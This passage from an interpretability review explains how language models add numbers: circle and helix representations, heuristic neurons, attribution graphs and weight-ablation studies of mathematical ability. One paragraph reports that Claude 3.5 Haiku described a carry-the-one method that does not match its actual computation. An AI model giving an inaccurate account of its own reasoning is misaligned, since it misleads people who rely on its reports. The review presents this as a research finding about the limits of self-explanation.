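| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
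| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beat patching heads one at a time, but on Llama-3.1-8B it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for single-head patching on the slowest task. Holding all later components fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. It improved specificity only on Qwen3-1.7B, where the best results for all five tasks, including addition, came from runs that used it. Compensation may therefore be a larger obstacle in some models than in others.

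The comparison of arithmetic and grammar also used EAP-IG, so the method's low specificity may have affected its results. On Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that EAP-IG tended to select the same heads for different tasks, with an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for exact patching. Some of the apparent sharing between arithmetic and other tasks could therefore come from the method. The separation between arithmetic and grammar in Qwen3-8B is harder to attribute to the method, because a bias toward shared components would tend to hide that separation.

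These removal tests leave a large gap in the evidence about arithmetic. The main experiments in *Slaying the Hydra* patched only attention heads, which seem to bring the numbers together, and not the late MLPs, where the result seems to appear.

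## The methods by which language models add

Attention heads bring 36 and 59 together at the last token and MLPs there produce 95, but many procedures could use that route. Researchers first worked out a complete procedure in much smaller transformers, which they trained from scratch only to add modulo a fixed number. We add modulo 7 when we count days of the week. If Sunday is day 0, four days after Friday (day 5) is day 9, which is the same as day 2, Tuesday.

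### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly learned these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became nearly perfect on the other pairs, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

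The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle. Let $p$ be the modulus and let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. The embedding of $a$ contains $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, which the attention and MLP layers do with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
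$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc.$$

The values of $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ depend only on $c$, so the network can store them as parameters and compute this last step as a weighted sum. The score is 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$ and lower for every other candidate.

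For Friday plus four days, $p$ is 7, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 4. With $k=1$, the number 5 is at the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

$$\cos 9w = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22,$$
$$\sin 9w = (-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) = 0.97.$$

These are also the coordinates of 2, because seven steps make a full turn. The network therefore never has to subtract 7. The candidates then score as follows.

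| Candidate $c$ | Score with $k=1$ | Score with $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Sunday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 (Monday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 (Tuesday) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 (Wednesday) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 (Thursday) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 (Friday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 (Saturday) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With $k=1$ alone, Tuesday scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding $k=2$ widens the margin to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer but have their next-highest values at different wrong answers. At modulus 113, the margin with $k=1$ alone would be about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

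They tested this account by replacing the activations of 433 neurons with simple combinations of sines and cosines. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss (the error measure that training minimises) rose by only 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while deleting everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. Explanations of neural networks are rarely this complete, but this network is tiny and has only one task.

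### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock and found that some networks learn a different one. The Clock has to multiply a number computed from $a$ by a number computed from $b$. Attention makes this possible because a head multiplies one token's vector by a weight that also depends on other tokens. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights in some of them, so that the heads could only add the vectors for $a$ and $b$. These networks still learned to add perfectly, using a procedure the researchers named the Pizza.

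The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or exactly opposite if the first factor is negative. The MLP can double the angle and discard the sign by taking absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then roughly

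$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, where their midpoint is close to the centre and has almost no direction. Modulo 7 with $k=1$, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. With $k=2$, it is 0.90 for 5 + 1, so a network with several circles can make up for the low scores that each circle gives some pairs.

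Both kinds of network got every sum right, but their scores differed. Zhong and colleagues reduced a fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and found that the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also trained networks whose attention was partly fixed and partly free. As the free share grew, the method changed sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, although the task was the same.

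Many networks use neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained represented numbers on circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others placed numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the study does not establish how these networks add.

A network can also look more disorderly than it is. In earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime, networks seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of mathematical tool. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so

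$$5 \times 4 = 3^5 \times 3^4 = 3^9 = 3^3 = 6,$$

and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. When the analysis uses the exponents instead of the numbers themselves, the embeddings need only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding. For addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single abstract algorithm covers the different circuits that networks learn. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how abstractly we describe it.

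### Numbers on a helix

General language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they usually add without a modulus. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in these models too. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Each model reads such a number as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the vector for $a$ is approximately a fixed matrix times a list of nine values, namely $a$ itself and the pair

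$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

Each pair goes round a circle once every $T$ numbers while $a$ grows steadily, which together trace a kind of helix.

On the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 36 is at positions 0, 1, 6 and 36, and 59 is at positions 1, 4, 9 and 59. Adding around each circle gives 1, 0, 5 and 95, which are the positions of 95. No step corresponds to carrying a 1. Neighbouring points on the circle of period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The shorter circles help distinguish these numbers. On the circle of period 2, for example, 94 and 96 are on the opposite side from 95.

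To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used a form of activation patching. They changed the first number in a sum, replaced the new number's vector in GPT-J with the helix approximation of the original number's vector, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34 at the most effective layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no real effect, so having nine adjustable directions doesn't by itself explain the result. The helix had about 95% of the real vector's effect when the task was to subtract 23, but only about 66% when the task was to multiply by 1.5.

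GPT-J represents the sum as a helix at the last token. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to that token, that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and that later MLPs convert this helix into scores for the answer. They interpreted this process as the Clock algorithm.

The evidence for the helix is good, but that for the Clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. They suspect that this step uses the trigonometric identities. They also say the Clock may be one of several methods working together, partly because the helix for the sum explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models'.

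### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama-3 models, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They patched individual neurons in Llama-3-8B and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the model were enough for most of its arithmetic. They then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.

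Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers in the problem. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and argue that the model reaches an answer by adding up the effects of many of them.

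As an invented example, suppose three neurons are active on 36 + 59. One adds a point to every answer from 90 to 99, another adds a point to every answer that ends in 5, and a third adds a point to every odd answer. Then 95 gets three points, while 85 and 97 get two each, although no neuron adds a point to 95 alone. If we remove the neuron for odd answers, 95 still leads by two points to one. If we remove the neuron for answers ending in 5, 95 ties with 91, 93, 97 and 99.

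Actually removing neurons had similarly partial effects. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. They also chose neurons separately for each problem, and found that removing those whose rules applied to it reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules didn't. This is good evidence that the neurons respond selectively to roughly the problems their rules cover. The matches are approximate, because a neuron was matched to a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with the problems the rule covers, with a threshold of 0.6.

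In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, which suggests that it didn't fail for lack of rules. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer, because they were less active than they should have been or raised the answer's score too little.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found no sign that the heuristics replaced an earlier method. The heuristics emerged gradually, and as soon as the model was good at arithmetic, removing the ones that matched a problem harmed its performance. By contrast, the network that learned addition modulo 113 memorised its training pairs before it acquired a general method.

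### The attribution graph for 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku that look like a small version of this bag. Individual neurons in a large model are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained millions of "features" to stand in for the model's MLPs. Only a few features are active on any one prompt, and researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. An attribution graph shows how strongly the active features in one prompt affect one another and the answer.

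In the graph for 36 + 59, one path works with approximate values. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for the last digits activate a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and promotes answers ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

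When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The graph contains something like the first step, but nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to add within a single run. The model's account is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

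The graph also omits part of the model's computation. According to the companion paper on the method, in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread, the graphs treat the attention weights as given, so they can't show why a head attended to 59. The features also don't reproduce all of the model's activity, and the rest appears in the graph as unexplained "error nodes". In one representative graph, features accounted for about 80% of the input to the important nodes. In the paper, the graphs are hypotheses to be tested with intervention experiments. The absence of a carry from the graph is therefore weaker evidence than the presence of the two paths, since the carry could be in the part that the graph leaves out.

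### Months, weekdays and hours

Language models also represent months and weekdays on circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle of twelve, which would be much like the way the small networks add modulo 113.

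Their main evidence comes from swapping activations between tasks. For each task, they trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the result, then replaced only the part of the activation along these directions. Swapping the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model output February, and across many such swaps the model was about as accurate as it normally is on months. Swapping the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14. Swaps into addition problems gave the predicted sum, or 100 more than it, over 60% of the time.

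The extra 100 is consistent with the helix, because every period that Kantamneni and Tegmark used divides 100. This means 14 and 114 have the same position on all four circles, and something else must distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place for months, since it never needs to.

The model does have a circle of months at the token that names the month. At the last token, however, a circle for the resulting month appears reliably only from layer 22, after the addition has taken place around layer 18. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to show that the model calculates with it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the helix is much stronger because they swapped the helix into the model's activations as well as plotting it.

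Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together produce a vector that points to the right position on its circle. *A geometric calculator*, a plain account by Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives the positions for 6 + 8 as 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. Those three positions fit numbers such as 4, 14 and 24, and the longer periods single out 14. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 made the model give more probability to answers next to the right one, as we would expect if these neurons distinguish odd numbers from even ones.

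Unlike in GPT-J, each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values. On months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one value mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to add. The Clock requires products of this kind. On ordinary sums, both values depend on both numbers, so the match with the Clock is less clear. The study covers one model and doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February.

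### Symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for heuristic neurons separately in symbolic problems, word problems and Python code, using three Llama-3 models. The neurons found for the three formats overlapped most when only the top 50 to 100 in each layer were included, which suggests that the formats share a core set. Removing the shared neurons from Llama-3-8B sharply reduced the score of the right answer, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect. A few hundred shared neurons per layer were also nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction when the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact.

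Naganna and colleagues next took problems that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

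The transfer is better evidence of a shared circuit than of what causes the failures. These neurons are in the layers that produce the answer, and in the successful run they already encode the correct one, so copying them may do little more than copy the answer. This can work only if both forms represent answers in much the same way. But the original mistake could have occurred much earlier, for example when the model identified which numbers to add in a word problem.

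The neurons' labels matched less well across the three forms than their locations did. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Partial agreement was much higher, because a neuron can have several labels. Averaged over pairs of forms, 75% of the labels that a neuron had in either form appeared in both. The same neurons seem to do similar work in all three forms, but a label found on symbolic problems doesn't fully describe a neuron's behaviour in the other forms.

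### Algorithm or heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark write that language models add with the Clock, and Nikankin and colleagues write that they use no robust algorithm. These claims conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 also has period 10. One that responds to sums from 150 to 180 is sensitive to the overall size of the result, which the line and the long periods represent. Claude's two paths also fit this pattern. Its rough estimate corresponds to the line and the long periods, and its last digit corresponds to period 10.

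Each account also explains something that the other doesn't. For Llama-3-8B on symbolic addition, nearly four in five of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned to shared neurons concern the result, not the numbers in the problem. But a label such as "active when the sum ends in 5" doesn't explain how a neuron can detect this before the model has produced the sum. The circles provide a possible explanation, since a neuron can combine the two numbers' positions on the circle of period 10. The heuristics show how uneven the work of individual neurons is, which a clean formula for the Clock leaves out.

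Researchers still disagree about how well the neurons work together. An algorithm should work for every pair of numbers in its range, while a collection of rules may have gaps. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B seem coordinated, because each group jointly produces the right position. GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong and has more trouble with larger numbers. It may be using a collection of rules with gaps, but a noisy version of the Clock would also make mistakes.

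The studies measured how much their accounts explain in different ways, so the figures below don't add up to a total.

| Study and model | What the experimenters did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, small network | Replaced 433 of 512 neurons with formulas | Accuracy unchanged |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Replaced the first number's vector with a helix | 86% of the real vector's effect |
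| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Kept 1% of neurons and averaged the rest | 80% of the sums completed |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Also replaced the inputs to those neurons with formulas | About 75% of the performance with the real inputs |
| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Kept only the arithmetic circuit | 0.96 of the full model's normalised score |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Kept only 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

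The 0.96 compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any token. It is not a measure of accuracy, because the right answer can come close to 1 on this measure even when another token scores higher.

Keeping some neurons unchanged and removing the rest shows where the model does its arithmetic, but doesn't test whether the researchers understand what those neurons do. Replacing activations with values from a formula is a better test of the explanation. By that standard, the trigonometric description of GPT-J's neurons is good but well short of what Nanda and colleagues achieved. Nikankin and colleagues only removed or kept neurons, so their experiments give no comparable figure for the heuristics. The 75% doesn't favour the Clock over a bag of heuristics, because the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron and would also fit many neurons that follow periodic rules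 of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe.

Researchers could try to distinguish the two explanations by replacing each neuron first with its heuristic, then with its part in the Clock, and comparing the resulting mistakes. If the model uses the Clock, the second replacement should reproduce its answers, including the wrong ones, on sums that were not used to fit the formulas.

All these experiments on general models used numbers that the model reads as single tokens. Models that split numbers into digits must also account for each digit's place, because the circle for a 3 doesn't show whether the digit stands for 3 or 30. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add longer numbers digit by digit. The transformer divided the problem into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different procedures for different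 positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that a general model that reads single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, also needs further steps to combine them.

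## Whether particular weights carry mathematical ability

Most of the experiments on addition altered activations, but if a lasting ability such as arithmetic has a location in a model, it should be in the weights. Several groups have looked for it by setting the weights that seem to matter for mathematics to zero and testing what the model can still do.

### Subtracting the weights that other tasks use

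Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced a procedure they named MathNeuro. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight connecting input $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over the tokens in a text. The researchers add up each weight's scores over a sample of mathematics problems, and separately over a sample from another task. In each layer, they select the few percent of weights that score highest for mathematics, then exclude from this set any weights that are also in the top few percent for the other task.

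Suppose a small matrix has two neurons and three inputs. The inputs have strengths 1, 5 and 2 on mathematics problems, and 2, 1 and 3 on reading questions. The weights and their scores are then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.4&0.3\\0.1&0.2&-0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad S_{\text{maths}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2.0&0.6\\0.1&1.0&1.6\end{pmatrix},\quad S_{\text{reading}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.8&0.4&0.9\\0.2&0.2&2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

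If we take the two highest-scoring weights for each task, we get −0.4 and −0.8 for mathematics, and −0.8 and 0.9 for reading. We exclude −0.8 because it scores highly on both tasks, which leaves −0.4 as the only weight specific to mathematics. The score doesn't measure what happens after the neuron, so a high-scoring weight may have little effect on the answer, and we can only find out whether it matters by removing it.

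Christ and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using GSM8K as the mathematics task and either RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a general knowledge test, as the non-mathematics task. Setting the chosen weights to zero almost eliminated correct answers on GSM8K in all five models. It lowered scores on RACE and MMLU about as much as removing the same number of random weights did. When the researchers skipped the subtraction, removing the top mathematics weights also ruined performance on the other tasks.

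In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights made up only 1.51% of the model when MMLU was the other task and 1.84% when it was RACE. The selection was also stable, since two random samples of at least 100 problems produced lists that agreed on about 95% of the weights. The procedure selects weights that score low on RACE or MMLU, so it is not very surprising that removing them preserves performance on those tests. It is more telling that removing the same weights also ruined performance on three other mathematics tests but mostly spared it on tests of everyday reasoning that were not used in the selection.

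These weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and Christ and colleagues infer that mathematical reasoning is spread throughout a model's parameters. But their procedure makes an even spread more likely, because it takes the same share of top weights from every layer before the subtraction. Even a layer that did nothing for mathematics would contribute some weights, unless exactly the same ones scored highest on both tasks.

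The random control is weak as well, because MathNeuro picks weights that carry strong signals. A better control would remove weights that score highly on reading but not on mathematics. If that also ruined performance on GSM8K, the weights MathNeuro picks would look much less specific to mathematics.

### Arithmetic or writing out the steps

In one GSM8K problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet and gets $15 from her parents and twice as much from her grandparents. The intact Llama model works out that she needs another $5. With the weights removed, it keeps repeating that Betty's parents or grandparents gave her $15 and never reaches an answer. A model that can't finish a solution scores zero whether or not it can add. RACE and MMLU only require the model to choose an option, so they would not reveal this damage. The weights might therefore be needed for step-by-step writing rather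 than mathematics.

Two observations suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The damaged model could still write a fluent paragraph in answer to a medical question, and it also did badly on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test.

A replication by Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, provides better evidence. They applied MathNeuro to three models in English, German, French and Hindi, and often removed far fewer weights. When they did, Llama 3.2 1B still wrote short solutions but made elementary mistakes such as "4 − 3 = 2" and "3 + 3 = 5". So the procedure seems to find weights necessary for arithmetic, along with others necessary for producing a solution at all.

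The table gives their English results for the top 1% of weights before the subtraction. RACE and MMLU questions have four options, so the last column includes only points above the 25% expected from guessing, as in the test of necessity.

| Model | Other task | GSM8K ability lost | Ability on the other task lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | RACE | 96% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 93% | 27% |
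| Qwen3 4B | RACE | 97% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 97% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RACE | 98% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 99% | 13% |

The effect is highly specific in most of these cases. It is less so with the top 15%, the share that Christ and colleagues found best for Llama 3.2 1B. At that share, RACE accuracy in the replication fell by 13.7% of its original value. Because the model originally scored only 37.9%, this fall amounts to 40% of its margin above guessing.

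Shomali and colleagues also removed random portions of the chosen weights. The harm grew roughly in proportion to the share removed and hardly depended on which weights were removed. The effect therefore seems to come from the weights collectively, because if a few were crucial, removing the portions that contained them would have done far more harm than removing others.

The mechanism can still be concentrated in a small part of the model. The 28 neurons that do much of the adding in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B have about 344,000 weights, because each neuron has two input weights and one output weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in the stream. Those are about 0.004% of the model's weights, and each may have little effect on its own.

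The chosen weights were only partly the same across languages, whereas we would expect the same ones in every language if they carried mathematical ability in general. The overlap between languages was well above chance and largest in the middle layers. English had the most mathematics weights and Hindi the fewest, in line with the models' accuracy. The sum 204 + 160 + 330 is the same in Hindi as in English, so some of the weights found in only one language may help the model read the problem or write the solution. To check, an experimenter could remove the weights found in English and test the model in Hindi.

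### Gains that are hard to interpret

Christ and colleagues also multiplied the chosen weights by a constant instead of removing them. The best factor for GSM8K was 1.1 for the four smaller models and 1.01 for the largest. Scores on GSM8K rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4 to 17%, while scores on RACE and MMLU hardly changed. Scaling random weights sometimes helped too, but not consistently. Some of the gain could be luck, because the researchers tried several factors and proportions of weights and reported the best, and because the test had only 200 problems, so a gain of 3 points means six more correct answers.

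A higher score may also not reflect better reasoning. In one problem, Mike and Johnson split a profit in the ratio 2 to 5, Johnson gets $2,500, and Mike spends $200 of his share. After scaling, Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered that Mike has $800 left, but it made two errors in its solution. It set up the wrong proportion, which led to $2x = 2500 \times 7$, and then concluded that $x$ is 3,500 instead of 8,750. The rest of the solution came out right because 3,500 happens to be the true total profit.

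In the replication, scaling mostly corrected arithmetic slips and did not change the plan of the solution. Before scaling, Llama 3.2 1B calculated that three orders of pastries cost $204, $160 and $330, but added them to get $734. After scaling, it produced the same steps and the correct total, $694. The English gains reached 9.7% in this model, but the changes in the two larger models ranged from −1.4% to 2.4%. Shomali and colleagues suggest that larger models have fewer slips to correct, and that 1.01 may have been too small a scaling factor for them.

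Removing weights can also raise scores. When the group removed about 16,000 of Qwen3 4B's top mathematics weights, the model's GSM8K score rose by 19.3%. Most of the gain came from the format of its answers. The scoring program searched for a sentence such as "The answer is 595", as in the worked examples in the prompt, but the intact model tended to write long solutions with headings and a differently worded conclusion. With a more lenient program that accepted any likely-looking number, the gain was 4.7%.

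Format can't explain the gain in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing at most about a thousand weights raised the strict score by 9.7% and the lenient score by 8.7%. The strict gain is as large as the best one from scaling. If strengthening and deleting supposed mathematics weights can improve a model's score by the same amount, a small improvement is weak evidence of what those weights do, and the near-total losses after larger removals are much better evidence.

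### Removing "quantitative reasoning"

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used removal to study tests instead of models. They defined ten abilities, including quantitative reasoning, long-term knowledge and contextual recall, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. They then scored every weight $\theta_j$ by

$$I_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right|,$$

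where $L$ is the model's loss on the questions for one ability. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, so unlike MathNeuro's score, it takes account of the weight's effect on the output.

For each ability, Kim and colleagues removed the top 1.024% of the MLP weights and measured the percentage reduction in above-chance performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the weights for quantitative reasoning reduced performance on GSM8K by only 6.0%. Performance on the same test fell by 9.1% when they removed the weights for long-term knowledge, and by 8.7% when they removed those for relationships between the people or things in a passage. Removing the quantitative weights had a much larger effect on HumanEval, a programming test, where it reduced performance by 22.7%.

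Kim and colleagues conclude that GSM8K draws on a mixture of abilities and that "mathematics test" is a poor description of it. That is plausible, since its problems are written as stories. But the result could equally mean that the procedure failed to find the weights for quantitative reasoning. Experts confirmed that the questions called for the intended abilities, but this doesn't establish that the highest-scoring weights supply those abilities. The method also has no subtraction step, so a weight that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions in general could appear on all ten lists.

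MathNeuro removes attention weights as well as MLP weights. When Kim and colleagues also removed both, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3% to 9.0% when they targeted quantitative reasoning and to 10.2% when they targeted contextual recall, so the choice of ability made almost no difference. In one example, the damaged model repeatedly divided 8 by 5 and multiplied the result by 5, much as the other damaged model kept returning to Betty's $15. Repetitive solutions may therefore be a common result of damage to important attention weights, whatever those weights are for. MathNeuro's subtraction should reduce this problem, but the loop in Betty's solution suggests that it doesn't remove it.

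### Directions that the model rarely needs

Another approach sorts the parts of a weight matrix without selecting them for mathematics. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from the idea that some changes to a model's weights raise its loss steeply while others barely affect it. How steeply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction is the curvature of the loss in that direction.

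The curvature measurements are averages over about 20 million tokens of text, so a low value can mean that a part of the model is specialised rather than useless. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 1 on every text, while another has a curvature of 100 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest. The second averages only 0.1, even though the model depends on it heavily for those few texts.

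In detail, they wrote each matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top,$$

where each piece responds to the part of the input along $v_j$ and produces output along $u_i$. They estimated its curvature as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. The factor $\mu_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text activates $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ how sensitive the loss is to output along $u_i$. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest from two of the MLP matrices. They then compared the model's scores with its original ones.

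| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions that require remembered facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be narrow. When asked how many sheep three cities have, the edited model wrote the same words as the original model up to "20 + 80 + 160 =", then gave 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of a harder test fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science part stayed at about 26%.

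Kim and colleagues give an example of the opposite kind. The problem asks how long Charisma walks in five days if she takes a five-minute walk during each hour of her eight-hour working day. After they removed MLP weights, their model did every multiplication correctly but chose the wrong numbers to multiply, and answered 12,000 minutes instead of 200. These two examples are what we would expect if planning a solution and calculating the result depended on different weights, but single examples can't establish that they do.

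Nobody selected the deleted pieces for their role in arithmetic, so the result avoids the circularity of testing weights on the kind of problem used to find them. Deleting them leaves most of the model's mathematical performance in place, so they are at most part of its causal basis. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss in arithmetic, both consistent with the curvature data. The model may have memorised many sums, in which case arithmetic suffers for the same reason as recitation. Or it may calculate with precise structures that it uses for little else, such as the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

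The errors might help settle this question. The edited model's 220 and the pastry total of $734 both have the right last digit, but the first is 40 too low and the second is 40 too high. A model might make such errors if it computed the last digit separately from the approximate size, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, and only the size computation were faulty. Two errors are too few to establish this, but a few hundred from the edited model would be easy to collect.

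### Parts larger than a weight

Individual weights may be the wrong place to look for mathematical ability. Rotating the residual stream changes a model's weights but not its behaviour, so a neuron that reads two numbers from the stream with weights 3 and 4 could do the same job with weights 5 and 0. MathNeuro might then select one weight instead of two, so its selection depends partly on the coordinates used for the residual stream.

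Parameter decomposition is meant to find more natural parts. Like Merullo and colleagues, its developers split matrices into components that each read one direction and write another, but a training procedure chooses the directions. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the first version of the method split a whole network into components that add up to the original, with only a few active on each input. A second version reduced the computation by using simpler components and learning to predict which ones are needed for each input.

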